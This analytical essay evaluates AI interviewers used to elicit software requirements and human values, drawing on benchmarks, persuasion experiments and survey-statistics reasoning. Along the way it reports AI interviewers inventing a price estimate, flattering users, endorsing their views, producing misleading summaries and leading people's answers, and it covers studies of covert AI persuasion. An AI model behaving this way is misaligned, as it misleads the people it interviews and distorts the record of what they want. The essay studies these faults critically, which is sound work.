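Jin and colleagues tested seven models, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step before asking a question. The figures are the share of hidden requirements the models found.

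| Model | Asking directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

No model found more than 1 per cent of the style requirements. Since the three categories are roughly similar in size, an interviewer that never asks about style cannot find much more than two thirds of the total. The metric weights all hidden requirements equally, but missing some does more harm than missing others. The shop owner will notice the wrong colours as soon as she sees a draft of her site, but she may not notice that it lacks her 40-euro rule until a customer refuses to pay.

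Stopping early explains some of the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about six turns, but GPT-5.2 used almost all of its 20 and did little better. The effective strategy ratios are harder to interpret because the published counts are inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.5 took about 600 turns across 101 interviews, but Jin and colleagues list only 116 clarifying and probing questions for it.

### How well the simulated user and the judge were checked

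To validate the simulated user, Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews, with 555 interviewer turns, and had it answer in place of the person. The simulated user and the person agreed on when to reveal a requirement with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. The simulated user revealed something the person had not in 8 per cent of the relevant cases, and held back something the person had revealed in 13 per cent. The judge's kappa with human experts was 0.78 for the type of question and 0.73 for whether the question targeted a hidden requirement.

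These are good values, but the first is less impressive because the simulated user in the replay received a label marking each question as relevant or not. Its kappa therefore partly measures whether it followed the label. The people it imitated were students working from role descriptions, not real clients, so a simulated user that works from a list should resemble them. Their interviews used the same salon and ski resort role-plays as those of Korn and colleagues, and the numbers match too.

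### Higher scores since then

*From Chat to Interview*, which the same research group released three months later, reports much higher scores. Its AI interviewer, OntoAgent, works through a checklist of things that websites usually need. The paper compares OntoAgent with several simpler interviewers, including the two versions of Korn and colleagues' chatbot and a model that follows the error criteria of Shen and colleagues.

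| Interviewer | All hidden requirements | Style only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.13 | below 0.01 |
| Korn and colleagues' long prompt | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Korn and colleagues' short prompt | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Prompt based on error criteria | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| OntoAgent | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The model found four times as many requirements with the prompt based on error criteria as with the plain one. This doesn't show that fewer errors bring better results, because nobody counted the errors in these interviews. Several of the criteria also name things to look for, such as alternatives and tacit knowledge, and that alone could explain the gain. The comparison between the two versions of the chatbot suggests that fewer errors may not help, since the long prompt, which Korn and colleagues had tuned to the error catalogue, did no better than the three-sentence one.

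The checklist accounts for much of OntoAgent's lead. Adding it to GPT-5.1 raised the score from 0.13 to 0.41, and rules for choosing and skipping topics accounted for the rest. With six other models in place of GPT-5.1, OntoAgent scored between 0.55 and 0.68, so the method mattered more than the model. However, OntoAgent built its checklist from the training half of the same coding benchmark that supplied the test websites. The checklist therefore reflected what such project descriptions usually specify, including their style, even though it was not based on the test projects themselves.

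In a small trial, six students played the salon or ski resort client in interviews with four of the interviewers. They rated OntoAgent highest for effectiveness, at 5.87 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the prompt based on error criteria. These ratings reflect the students' opinions of the interviews, not counts of requirements.

All these ReqElicitGym scores come from models released by January 2026. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a similar task. Each model had to question a simulated business user, who revealed details only when asked, and then build an AI agent for the business, such as one that checks invoices. Claude Opus 5 elicited 65 per cent of the requirements, the most of any model. People doing the same tasks elicited 83 per cent, though only two people did each task.

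Srivastava and colleagues also tested how well each finished agent worked. Among attempts at the same task, the share of requirements elicited had a correlation of 0.34 with the agent's performance, so elicitation accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of this correlation arises because stronger models are better at both eliciting and building. Within groups of similarly capable models, the correlation was −0.12 for weak models, −0.15 for medium ones and 0.29 for strong ones. Bano and colleagues could not predict a specification mark from errors in nine teams' interviews, which is unsurprising when even a direct count of elicited requirements predicts the final product so loosely.

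### A user who cannot be led

The simulated user in ReqElicitGym has no opinions beyond its list. Suppose it plays the shop owner and the interviewer asks, "You'll want customers to pay online, won't you?" If online payment is not on the list, the simulated user will reply that it doesn't care about that, whereas a real owner might well say yes. If online payment is on the list, the question succeeds just as an open question about payment would. A leading question therefore wastes at most one turn, the same as any other question that finds nothing.

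A simulated user that reliably rejects everything it does not want favours interviewers that guess. When a project description only mentions a topic, OntoAgent's checklist supplies a question of the form "Do you need...?", and OntoAgent records a requirement if the user confirms it. This is efficient with such a user, but people who tend to agree would leave OntoAgent with a longer and less accurate list. Its score in ReqElicitGym does not show how much longer the list would be.

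ReqElicitGym also gives credit as soon as a question targets a hidden requirement. The interviewer does not have to write anything down, so it could misunderstand the answer or leave it out of a summary without losing a point.

How a simulated user discloses its requirements can affect results more than the tested system's design. In *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that recommend books, the success rate for the same requests fell from 0.975 to 0.756 when agents had to ask for the requirements, and to 0.283 when the user never stated some of them. Search method and catalogue size made much less difference. The next planned step is to check the simulated users against people.

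If a language model improvised the client without the list, an interviewer could talk the client into new requirements, but models are unreliable stand-ins for people's requirements. *Context-aware LLMs for healthcare requirements engineering* compared 1,350 sets of requirements written by three models with those of human experts. The resemblance was consistently low, and telling the models to answer as a pediatrician or geneticist hardly changed it. The models were also very consistent from one run to the next, so repeating a simulation many times would not reveal that it was wrong. A simulated owner who gives in to leading questions would be useful only if she gave in about as often as real owners do, which researchers would first have to measure in people.

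### What recall leaves out

Suppose the shop owner has eight real requirements, and two AI interviewers question her separately. Interviewer A asks neutral, open questions and records four requirements, all of them real. Interviewer B suggests one feature after another and records nine requirements, seven of them real. The other two are a loyalty scheme and online payment, which she agreed to because they sounded reasonable.

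| | Recorded | Real | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer A | 4 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Interviewer B | 9 | 7 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7/9 = 0.78 |

B is far better by recall alone, but an error score that counted leading questions would put A first. Neither ranking shows which interview served the owner better, because that depends on how much harm each mistake does. A missed four requirements, while B missed one and added two that the owner did not want. If an unwanted feature does *c* times as much harm as a missed requirement, the total harm is 4 for A and 1 + 2*c* for B, so B is the better interviewer if *c* is below 1.5.

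It could be higher or lower than that. The owner will probably notice a missing requirement once she tries to work without it, and the developer can add it then. But she may never question a loyalty scheme she believes she asked for, and she will keep paying for its upkeep. On the other hand, removing an unwanted feature is sometimes easy, and adding a forgotten one may mean redesigning half the system.

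In ReqElicitGym, the simulated owner would have rejected both unwanted features. B would have recorded seven requirements, all of them real, for a precision of 1.00. The result would not have shown the harm done by B's leading questions.

Like Korn and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, *From Chat to Interview* and Srivastava and colleagues report recall but not precision.

*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) reports precision, but for a different task. Its system, LENS, extracts stated requirements from transcripts of industry interviews. At its best setting, it found all of them (100 per cent recall), and 73 per cent of what it extracted was correct (precision). Two thirds of the false requirements came from remarks that someone did a job by hand, which LENS treated as a wish to automate it. Another 17 per cent came from phrases such as "right?",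 which speakers used to confirm something that already existed.

An AI interviewer could make the same mistakes in its own notes, so these figures are a useful warning. But the figures measure whether LENS interpreted the transcript correctly, not whether the interviewer influenced the answers. If an interviewer had talked someone into asking for a loyalty scheme, the request would be in the transcript and LENS would correctly extract it. Appan and Browne's accuracy measure comes closer to capturing that influence, because it compares what users said after hearing false information with what was true.

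Researchers could measure precision with the role-play that Korn and colleagues used. Each role description would list what the client needs and some plausible features that the client has considered and rejected, without telling the participant to defend those decisions. Half the participants would get an AI interviewer that asks neutral questions, and the other half would get one that makes suggestions. Reviewers would then compare the interviewer's final list with the role description, and separate raters would score the errors. Role-players might still resist suggestions more than real clients would, because they have just read what they are supposed to want. Details that a participant made up to answer a reasonable question would need their own category, since the description lists them as neither needed nor rejected. The researchers would need about 85 interviews to have an 80 per cent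 chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the error score and either recall or precision.

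## Faults of AI interviewers that the catalogues leave out

A study like that would score interviews with the existing error lists, which were written with only human interviewers in mind. If AI interviewers mostly fail in ways that the lists omit, the correlation could be weak even though those failures do a lot of damage. The omissions matter for premise 4, that the list covers the main ways an AI interviewer fails. Premise 2, that an error does the same harm when an AI makes it, also depends on how people answer an AI.

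### Which catalogue entries fit an AI

The 33 statements of the 2019 questionnaire can be sorted by whether an AI interviewer can make the error:

| | Statements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in much the same form | All those on question formulation, question omission and order | 17 |
| Yes, but in a different form | Unnatural dialogue, poor communication, poor listening, lack of confidence, overconfidence, passivity, unprofessional behaviour, lack of rapport, influencing the customer, poor use of time, lack of domain preparation, lack of planning | 12 |
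| Mainly if it speaks aloud | Unclear voice, interrupting, long pauses | 3 |
| No | Lack of coordination in a team | 1 |

Team coordination problems also have a loose parallel in AI interviewers. For *Can AI interview?* (2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues built an AI interviewer from three components, which decided whether to skip a question, reworded questions and wrote follow-ups. On the first day of their experiment, it repeated questions and in one interview produced long passages unrelated to the topic. The researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system.

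Errors of voice and timing return when an AI interviewer speaks. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice-based AI interviewed 15 students about their use of AI tools. It sometimes cut students off, apparently because the software treated a pause as the end of an answer, and sometimes stayed silent so long that they wondered whether it was still running. It ran on a version of GPT-4o from June 2025, so its error rates are weak evidence about newer models.

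Human analysts who aren't listening often reveal it by asking about something the customer has just explained. An AI can acknowledge an answer warmly and then not use it. Of the 428 turns that Zhang and colleagues coded, 116 contained only an acknowledgement and 30 restated what the person had said. Only 21 were coded as asking for an example or more detail, although some turns with several questions may have done so too. One student complained that the bot "just kept saying, wow, that's interesting". Students who thought it was listening pointed to its paraphrases. A rater skimming the transcript might mistake the acknowledgements for good listening.

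**Rapport.** When the student analysts failed to build rapport, it was usually because they skipped the small talk. An AI produces small talk easily, but that may not be what puts people at ease. Five of the 15 students said they were more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or judged. One, who spoke English as a second language, liked that the bot didn't get confused. These benefits came largely from having no human listener, so a rater who looks for friendly remarks will miss them.

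**Overconfidence.** The questionnaire covers whether the analyst appeared overconfident or arrogant, but an AI can be polite and still make things up. Korn and colleagues' chatbot invented its price estimate because the interviewee asked for one. Most clients could not tell that such a figure has no basis. If an AI interviewer told the owner of the bicycle repair shop that her website would cost 15,000 euros, she might drop the list of the day's jobs to save money. In the transcript, she would appear to have changed her mind for a sensible reason. Appan and Browne's experiment showed the harm such false information can do, but no statement in the questionnaire covers it.

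### Too many questions, an e-mail address and a hasty ending

Korn and colleagues instructed the AI interviewer to ask only one or two questions at a time, but this did not prevent crowded turns. In one ski resort interview, the interviewer asked in a single turn how many staff would use the system, what their roles were, whether those roles needed different access, and what access each should have. The participant gave a long and fairly complete answer.

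Other people answer only part of such a turn. Zhang and colleagues had also told their bot to ask one question at a time, but 66 of its 230 turns with a question (28.7 per cent) contained at least two. Participants frequently answered the first and ignored the rest, so the order of the questions determines which ones go unanswered. In an example from Korn and colleagues, the chatbot asks whether the software should track stock, warn when it runs low or manage orders from suppliers. It then asks how the stakeholder manages supplies at present, which is the most valuable question for a requirements engineer but the easiest to overlook because it comes last.

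A rater could mark a turn like this as long and overly complex, but each question in it may be short and simple. Shen and colleagues' criterion about several kinds of requirement doesn't fit if all the questions concern the same kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest having the software check each turn against the rule before the person hears it, though this could add to the pauses in a spoken interview.

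In another interview, Korn and colleagues' chatbot asked for the participant's e-mail address to arrange a follow-up meeting. This would be a normal request from a human analyst, but Korn and colleagues object to the chatbot making it on privacy grounds. The request could also affect the answers, especially in value elicitation. One of Zhang and colleagues' students said the interview felt "more anonymous", and someone who speaks freely for that reason may become more guarded after giving an e-mail address.

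An AI can also end an interview at the wrong time. Korn and colleagues' chatbot ended interviews quickly when people seemed impatient, and Zhang and colleagues' bot ended one while the student was still engaged. In Ivey and colleagues' pilot tests, participants could get stuck with an AI that had no more questions and no way to end the interview. The questionnaire's statement about managing time could cover all of these faults, but Korn and colleagues had removed it along with the rest of the planning category.

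Shortening an interview when the person becomes impatient is polite, but it can bias the results when a developer pools many interviews. If people with little time or little interest in AI always get shorter interviews, the developer will learn less about their preferences than about those of patient people.

Discomfort, unlike impatience, may not show in the conversation. In Ivey and colleagues' study, people who were uneasy about topics such as discrimination often did not tell the AI. Instead, they reported the question with a button or left a note in the survey afterwards, so a rater who read only the conversation might see nothing wrong.

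### Agreeing with the person and tidying up the answers

The questionnaire has a statement about trying to influence the customer but none about agreeing with whatever the customer says, a behaviour known in language models as sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined 10,019 conversations between people and a chatbot, and found that the chatbot usually raised more considerations for what the person was already inclined to do than against it. In replies to standard opening messages covering 30 decision tasks, the chatbot gave mostly supporting arguments in 24 tasks and mostly opposing ones in 2. It flattered the user in 29 tasks and criticised the user in none.

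These were not interviews, so the figures don't show how often an AI interviewer would do this, but Zhang and colleagues' bot did it at least sometimes. When a student suggested that AI could generate data and simulations for training new employees, the bot called these great examples, which was harmless encouragement. It then gave its own opinion on the question it was supposed to be asking about, saying that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes", though it went on to ask about possible downsides.

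An interviewer who agrees with an answer can stop the person from thinking further. The retired teacher moved on from her first answer, that an AI model should refuse to write the boy's essay, only because the interviewer asked why. If the interviewer had replied that refusing would certainly protect his education, she might have stopped there. A rater who marks only questions would skip that reply because it is not a question. A rater using Shen and colleagues' criterion about unjustified assumptions would record that the interviewer had not probed her assumption, but would treat endorsing it the same as ignoring it.

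An interviewer can also get the summary wrong, but the questionnaire only has a statement penalising its omission. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that AI-generated summaries may omit, reorganise or alter details, and recommends checking them whenever possible. Added details are relatively easy to catch, because the shop owner can say that she never asked for online payment.

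A summary that makes someone's view neater than it was is harder to catch. Suppose the teacher says the model should help the boy find an argument, but she isn't sure it would stop there, and her own grandson would probably talk it into writing the whole thing. The interviewer might summarise this as a preference for guided help over refusal. She would probably confirm the summary because it is true, even though it omits her doubts. A developer who analyses only the summaries would not find out about them.

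Raters could score a summary by counting the points that have no source in the transcript and noting what the summary left out. For spoken interviews, they may also need the recording, because the transcript may contain errors. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), which describes an AI that conducted a 123-question telephone survey, lists accurate real-time transcription among the remaining difficulties.

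### How people answer an AI

Guven and colleagues compared AI and human interviewers by randomly assigning students to a text-chat interview with either an AI or one of two people who had some training but were not experts. The interviews were about times when the students had needed help with their studies. All the interviewers used the same guide, and the students knew whether theirs was an AI or a person. The researchers discarded four AI interviews from the first day, which left 41 interviews in total.

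| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 20 | 21 |
| Median length in minutes | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI collected more text mainly because it produced its next question in about 3 seconds, while the human interviewers took 39. Individual answers did not differ statistically significantly in length or specificity, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points in specificity. The AI was also a small model with 7 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and the human interviewers could not use their voices or faces.

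Differences in speed complicate error scores. If an AI and a human interviewer each made an error in one question out of ten, the AI would make about three errors per interview and the human one or two, because the AI asks more questions. Raters would have to divide the errors by the number of questions to see that the error rates were equal.

Five students skipped a total of 22 questions from the AI interviewer, while nobody skipped a question from a human interviewer. Guven and colleagues suggest that declining may be less awkward with a machine, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that its many follow-ups felt repetitive. Skipping could even be an advantage if students would otherwise have made up an answer to be polite.

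The experiment is weak evidence about drop-out, because the students were in a room on campus and would get a free lunch afterwards. Satisfaction figures can also exclude people who drop out. In the AI telephone survey, 86 per cent of those who completed it reported a neutral or positive experience, but that figure leaves out everyone who hung up.

Advice conflicts on whether to use AI interviewers for sensitive topics. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for subjects such as money and sexuality, where people may give a human interviewer the socially acceptable answer. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* advises against using AI interviews as the only method for such topics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to mention something to an AI but less inclined to explain it fully. One of their students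 "didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into all the answers. An AI might therefore be good at finding out whether someone has debts but worse at finding out how they came about. People who feel comfortable with an AI may still not be candid, so to measure candour, researchers would have to ask about facts that they could check against records.

*Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, reports the largest experiment comparing human and AI interviewers, in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, some applicants could choose their interviewer, and the main results compare the 53,660 applications that the researchers assigned to one or the other. Applicants whom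 the AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, and were also more likely to start the job and to stay, at least in the short term. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted roughly 7 per cent of the AI interviews.

This is good evidence that AI interviews can be useful, because the researchers measured the results separately from the interviewer's conduct. But job applicants have a strong incentive to answer fully, and recruiters want to learn whether applicants are suitable rather than what they prefer. A leading question might help an applicant by hinting at the right answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether an AI interviewer changes people's preferences.

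### What the persuasion studies imply

An AI's leading question could do more harm than a person's if people are less inclined to contradict an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They apparently saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI's position was fixed.

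If interviews work the same way, the shop owner is less likely to object to "You'll want customers to pay online, won't you?" when she knows an AI is asking. But correcting an interviewer is different from winning an argument. Even if she thinks the AI has no real opinions, she has a reason to say no, because the system it specifies will be hers. Tomaino's experiments don't show which of these matters more.

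In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI trying to persuade people beat every group of human persuaders. It moved people's views on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues, had researched them in advance and could win cash bonuses. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

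These models had instructions to persuade, so the experiments do not show that an AI told to find out what people think will change their minds by accident. An interviewer that asks short questions also supplies little information. Still, the restricted AI matched coached debaters who had moved opinions by nearly 10 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, so brevity alone offers little protection. An interviewer that explains every option at length before asking for a choice has even more scope for influence.

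In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically compatible with no effect. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

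A slight slant in an AI interviewer may matter more than the first figure suggests. Covert argument had little effect partly because there was rarely an opportunity for it. Basic income never came up in conversation for 40 per cent of the people assigned to it, whereas an interview always covers its subject. The 21 points are not a good estimate for an interviewer either, because that chatbot was meant to change people's minds.

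Rarity is only part of the explanation. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations on the researchers' full scale of opinion. If it came entirely from the 60 per cent who were exposed, their average shift was about 0.06, a sixth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. A few passing remarks evidently change opinions much less than a sustained argument does, which is mildly reassuring about an interviewer that occasionally makes a slanted comment.

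A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to an interview. Participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented either a favourable view or a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. An interviewer that slanted a whole conversation might have a similar effect. Unintended leading is probably weaker because it is less consistent, but none of these experiments measured it. To measure it, researchers could give an AI interviewer neutral instructions, have raters mark its leading questions, and compare interviewees' views afterwards with those of people who were not interviewed.

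### One interviewer for everyone

Even a small influence from an AI interviewer can matter, because the same AI may interview everyone. Survey researchers have long studied how answers vary with the interviewer. For example, *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items* (2026) estimates how interviewers' expected response rates affect response to questions about income and wealth.

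Suppose each interviewer shifts the answers she collects up or down by some amount of her own. With many interviewers, these shifts partly cancel out. With only one, they can't. If *n* people each answer once, and each interviewer holds *m* interviews, the variance of the average answer is

variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here σ² is the variance of individual answers, and ρ (rho) is the share of that variance due to the interviewer. The formula adds two sources of error. The interviewers' shifts contribute ρσ² divided by the number of interviewers, n/m, and all other differences between answers contribute (1 − ρ)σ² divided by the number of people.

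The table shows the standard error, the square root of this variance, for 1,000 interviews with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.02.

| Interviewers | Interviews each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.145 |

An average is about four times as uncertain when one interviewer holds all the interviews as when 50 interviewers share them. On a yes/no question that divides people evenly, the standard deviation (σ) is 0.5, so the standard error is about 7 percentage points with one interviewer and under 2 with 50. Holding more interviews with the same interviewer barely helps, because the interviewer's effect on the answers does not shrink as the sample grows. Even with 80,508 interviews, the number in Anthropic's large study, the standard error for a single interviewer would still be 0.141σ, or about 7 percentage points on this question.

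This calculation assumes that ρ is about the same for an AI as for a human interviewer. For an AI, ρ describes how much answers would vary between the models and prompts that a researcher might have used. Nobody appears to have published a measurement. A study with only one AI interviewer cannot provide one, because any shift the interviewer causes in the answers is the same in every interview and cannot be distinguished from the participants' own opinion.

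The AI's ρ could well be lower than a person's, since a text-based interviewer has no accent, age or facial expression for respondents to react to. A value of 0.02 means that a typical interviewer shifts answers by 0.14 standard deviations, nearly as much as the chatbot designed to favour social media did. That seems like a lot for an AI with neutral instructions. But a single AI would need a ρ of about 0.0004 to match the precision of the 50 human interviewers in this example.

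The formula also assumes that an interviewer shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. An AI that agrees with everybody may instead push people who already disagree further apart, so the average could be correct while the disagreement looked stronger than it was. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than averages if the AI shifts both groups equally, because the shift cancels out, but they can mislead if, for example, younger people resist its suggestions more than older people do.

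Error scores do not record which answer a leading question favours. Suppose 50 human interviewers each ask three leading questions per interview, favouring different answers, while an AI asks one per interview and always favours the same answer. The AI gets the better score, yet the average of the answers it collects may be further from what people think. Raters would notice this only by comparing leading questions across interviews.

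Researchers can reduce the problem by using several models and prompts and assigning people to them at random. Five AI interviewers would halve the standard error in the example, and differences between their results would give a rough estimate of ρ. Any slant that all five share would remain, and models trained on similar data may share a good deal. Keeping each version fixed also helps. Guven and colleagues ran their own copy of a model partly because companies can update commercial ones without notice. An update during a study would give early and late participants different interviewers.

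## How a software stakeholder differs from a person asked about values for AI training

An AI interviewer that stays the same throughout a study may still talk to people in quite different positions. Premise 5 of the argument for transfer is that a person whose values a company wants to learn, such as the retired teacher, has the same relationship to the interviewer as a software stakeholder does.

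A person asked about values for AI training still counts as a stakeholder, because the term covers anyone a system affects, and AI models affect her. *Stakeholders in Requirements Engineering* (Glinz and Wieringa, 2007) explains that requirements engineers adopted the word in the 1990s because "client", "customer" and "user" had become too narrow.

The catalogue by Bano and colleagues comes from interviews with one kind of stakeholder, a business owner paying for the system. For the premise to hold, the teacher would also have to resemble that owner in the respects the catalogue relies on.

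### Facts about a business and a claim to be heard

A developer interviews the owner of the bicycle repair shop because she knows things the developer needs to know, such as what happens when a mechanic finds a second fault. Other stakeholders will run the system, build it, pay for it or regulate it, and some will be worse off because of it. Glinz and Wieringa call this last group negative stakeholders, and rank all the roles by the risk of neglecting them. A role is critical if neglect could kill the project or make the system useless, major if neglect would significantly damage the system, and minor if it would make little difference. Since the ranking measures damage to the project, people whom the system harms may count as minor if they cannot harm the project.

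The teacher also knows useful things, such as what pupils learn from writing a bad essay. But a company may have reason to ask her even if it has already heard everything she knows from others. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that developers should not decide alone how language models behave. On that view, she has a claim to be heard because the models affect her.

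Raters should therefore judge an uneventful interview differently in the two settings. If the shop owner says nothing new in 15 minutes, the analyst has probably asked irrelevant questions or failed to probe. If the teacher gives the same answer as 500 people before her, the interview may still have gone well, because the company now knows that one more person holds that view.

An interviewer can also be vague with the teacher by not making clear on whose behalf she should answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) distinguishes what people want for themselves from what they think is best overall, including for others. In its hypothetical example, a company asks people whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but their answers don't show whether they think such a model would be fair to the writers.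 "Would you like an AI that helps with essays?" has the same problem when the teacher has no essays to write, because she could answer for herself, for the boy or for schools in general. Under the catalogues, a question with several meanings is an error, but a rater used to business interviews may not notice this ambiguity, since a shop owner rarely has to wonder whom she is answering for.

### Deciding and advising

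A repair shop owner who is asked what her software should do can decide that extra repairs over 40 euros need the customer's approval, because it is her business and her money, whereas a teacher who is asked about values for AI training can only advise.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. Researchers and AI models turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes to the document. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that a single conversation does not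 reveal, such as large-scale manipulation.

These considerations are sensible, but they mean that an answer can be clear, sincere and correctly recorded and still change nothing. Unlike the shop owner, the teacher may not know roughly how much her answer counts, and an interviewer that asks her "What rules should AI models follow?" can easily give the impression that she is setting them. The catalogues of interviewer errors don't include exaggerating the influence of an answer. Many people would be suspicious anyway. In the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans, only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 per cent who trusted independent experts (Anthropic, 2026).

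Because of the difference in authority, the questionnaire's statement that the analyst "did not ask questions about feature prioritisation" also has to be adapted for the teacher. The shop owner has to say which features she would give up if the money ran out. The teacher has no budget, but her values can conflict, for instance if she wants a model to respect the boy's wishes and also serve his education. Huang and colleagues gave all the principles they collected equal weight and left the model to choose between conflicting ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants did not weigh principles against each other either. If an interviewer doesn't ask the teacher which of her values should give way, the company or the model will decide for her, so the omission is at least as serious as in a software interview.

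### Roles and samples

To choose whom to interview about the booking system, a developer lists the roles involved, ranks them and picks someone to represent each important one. One mechanic may be enough if all the mechanics work the same way. The shop has two mechanics and 900 customers, but those numbers don't affect the choice.

Value elicitation often aims to find out how many people hold a view, so the result depends on who takes part. The table below covers the exercises by Huang and colleagues and by OpenAI, and three by Anthropic.

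| Exercise | People | Basis of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and voting on principles | 1,002 | Matched to US adults by age, gender, income and geography, without people unfamiliar with generative AI |
| Ranking answers | About 1,000 | Residents of 19 countries who could read English |
| First AI interviews | 1,250 | Occupation |
| Large AI interview study | 80,508 | Anyone with a Claude.ai account who accepted an invitation |
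| Public Record survey | 51,993 | Quotas by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity, then weighting to match the US population aged 16 and over |

The first AI interviews come closest to selecting people by role. Anthropic interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce and 125 scientists. The rest were creative professionals. Scientists were a tenth of the group, far more than their share of the workforce. Overrepresenting them is reasonable if the aim is to learn how scientists use AI, but it would distort an average of everyone's opinions.

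The large interview study had the most participants but the least control over who took part. About 23,000 came from North America and 5,000 from South Asia, though South Asia has several times as many people. Anthropic itself cautions that the participants were active users who had already found Claude worth using.

The Public Record included people who don't use AI, so its results give a rough estimate of how much the choice of participants matters. In that survey, 64 per cent of Americans worried that AI would cost jobs. The figure was 70 per cent among people who never use AI and 54 per cent among those who use it at work every day. In the interviews, only 24.6 per cent of North Americans raised concerns about jobs or the economy. If the interviewees resembled the daily users in the survey, the choice of participants explains about 10 points of the 39-point gap. Much of the rest probably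 comes from differences in the questions. The survey offered a list of 20 possible harms, while the interviewer asked about people's hopes and then asked an open question about ways AI could develop that would go against what they valued.

The statement that the analyst "did not ask for additional stakeholders" makes little sense in such a study. An interviewer that asked the teacher whom else to talk to, and then interviewed them, would collect a group of people much like her. She might still be able to name people her proposed rule would affect, such as pupils with dyslexia, and the researchers could then check whether their sample included any. But whoever designs the study is mainly responsible for deciding whom to interview, and an error score for a single interview cannot detect a gap in the sample. Even if all 80,508 transcripts were faultless, the study would still include nobody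 who refuses to use AI.

Many of the student teams that Bano and colleagues studied did not ask about other stakeholders. Bano and colleagues mention two possible reasons from earlier research, which are that analysts may think it obvious who the stakeholders are, or may prefer to avoid conflicts between stakeholders. A company might survey only its own users for either reason.

### A booking system and a model's conduct

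The booking system has a limited job, and the developer can list most of the situations it will have to handle. The teacher's answer was about one boy and one essay. The company also needs to know what the model should do with a eulogy, a job application, or homework from an adult who is learning to read, so someone has to extend her answer to these cases.

Huang and colleagues asked for general principles, but note that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. OpenAI asked about particular answers and then had to guess the rule behind people's choices, which it describes as "not an exact science". An interviewer can explore both principles and particular answers by varying the case, for example by asking whether the teacher's answer would be the same if the boy were eleven, had written a draft, or had to hand in the essay in an hour. Shen and colleagues' criterion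 about considering alternatives could cover such questions, but the alternatives would be different situations, whereas in a software interview they are different ways to meet a need.

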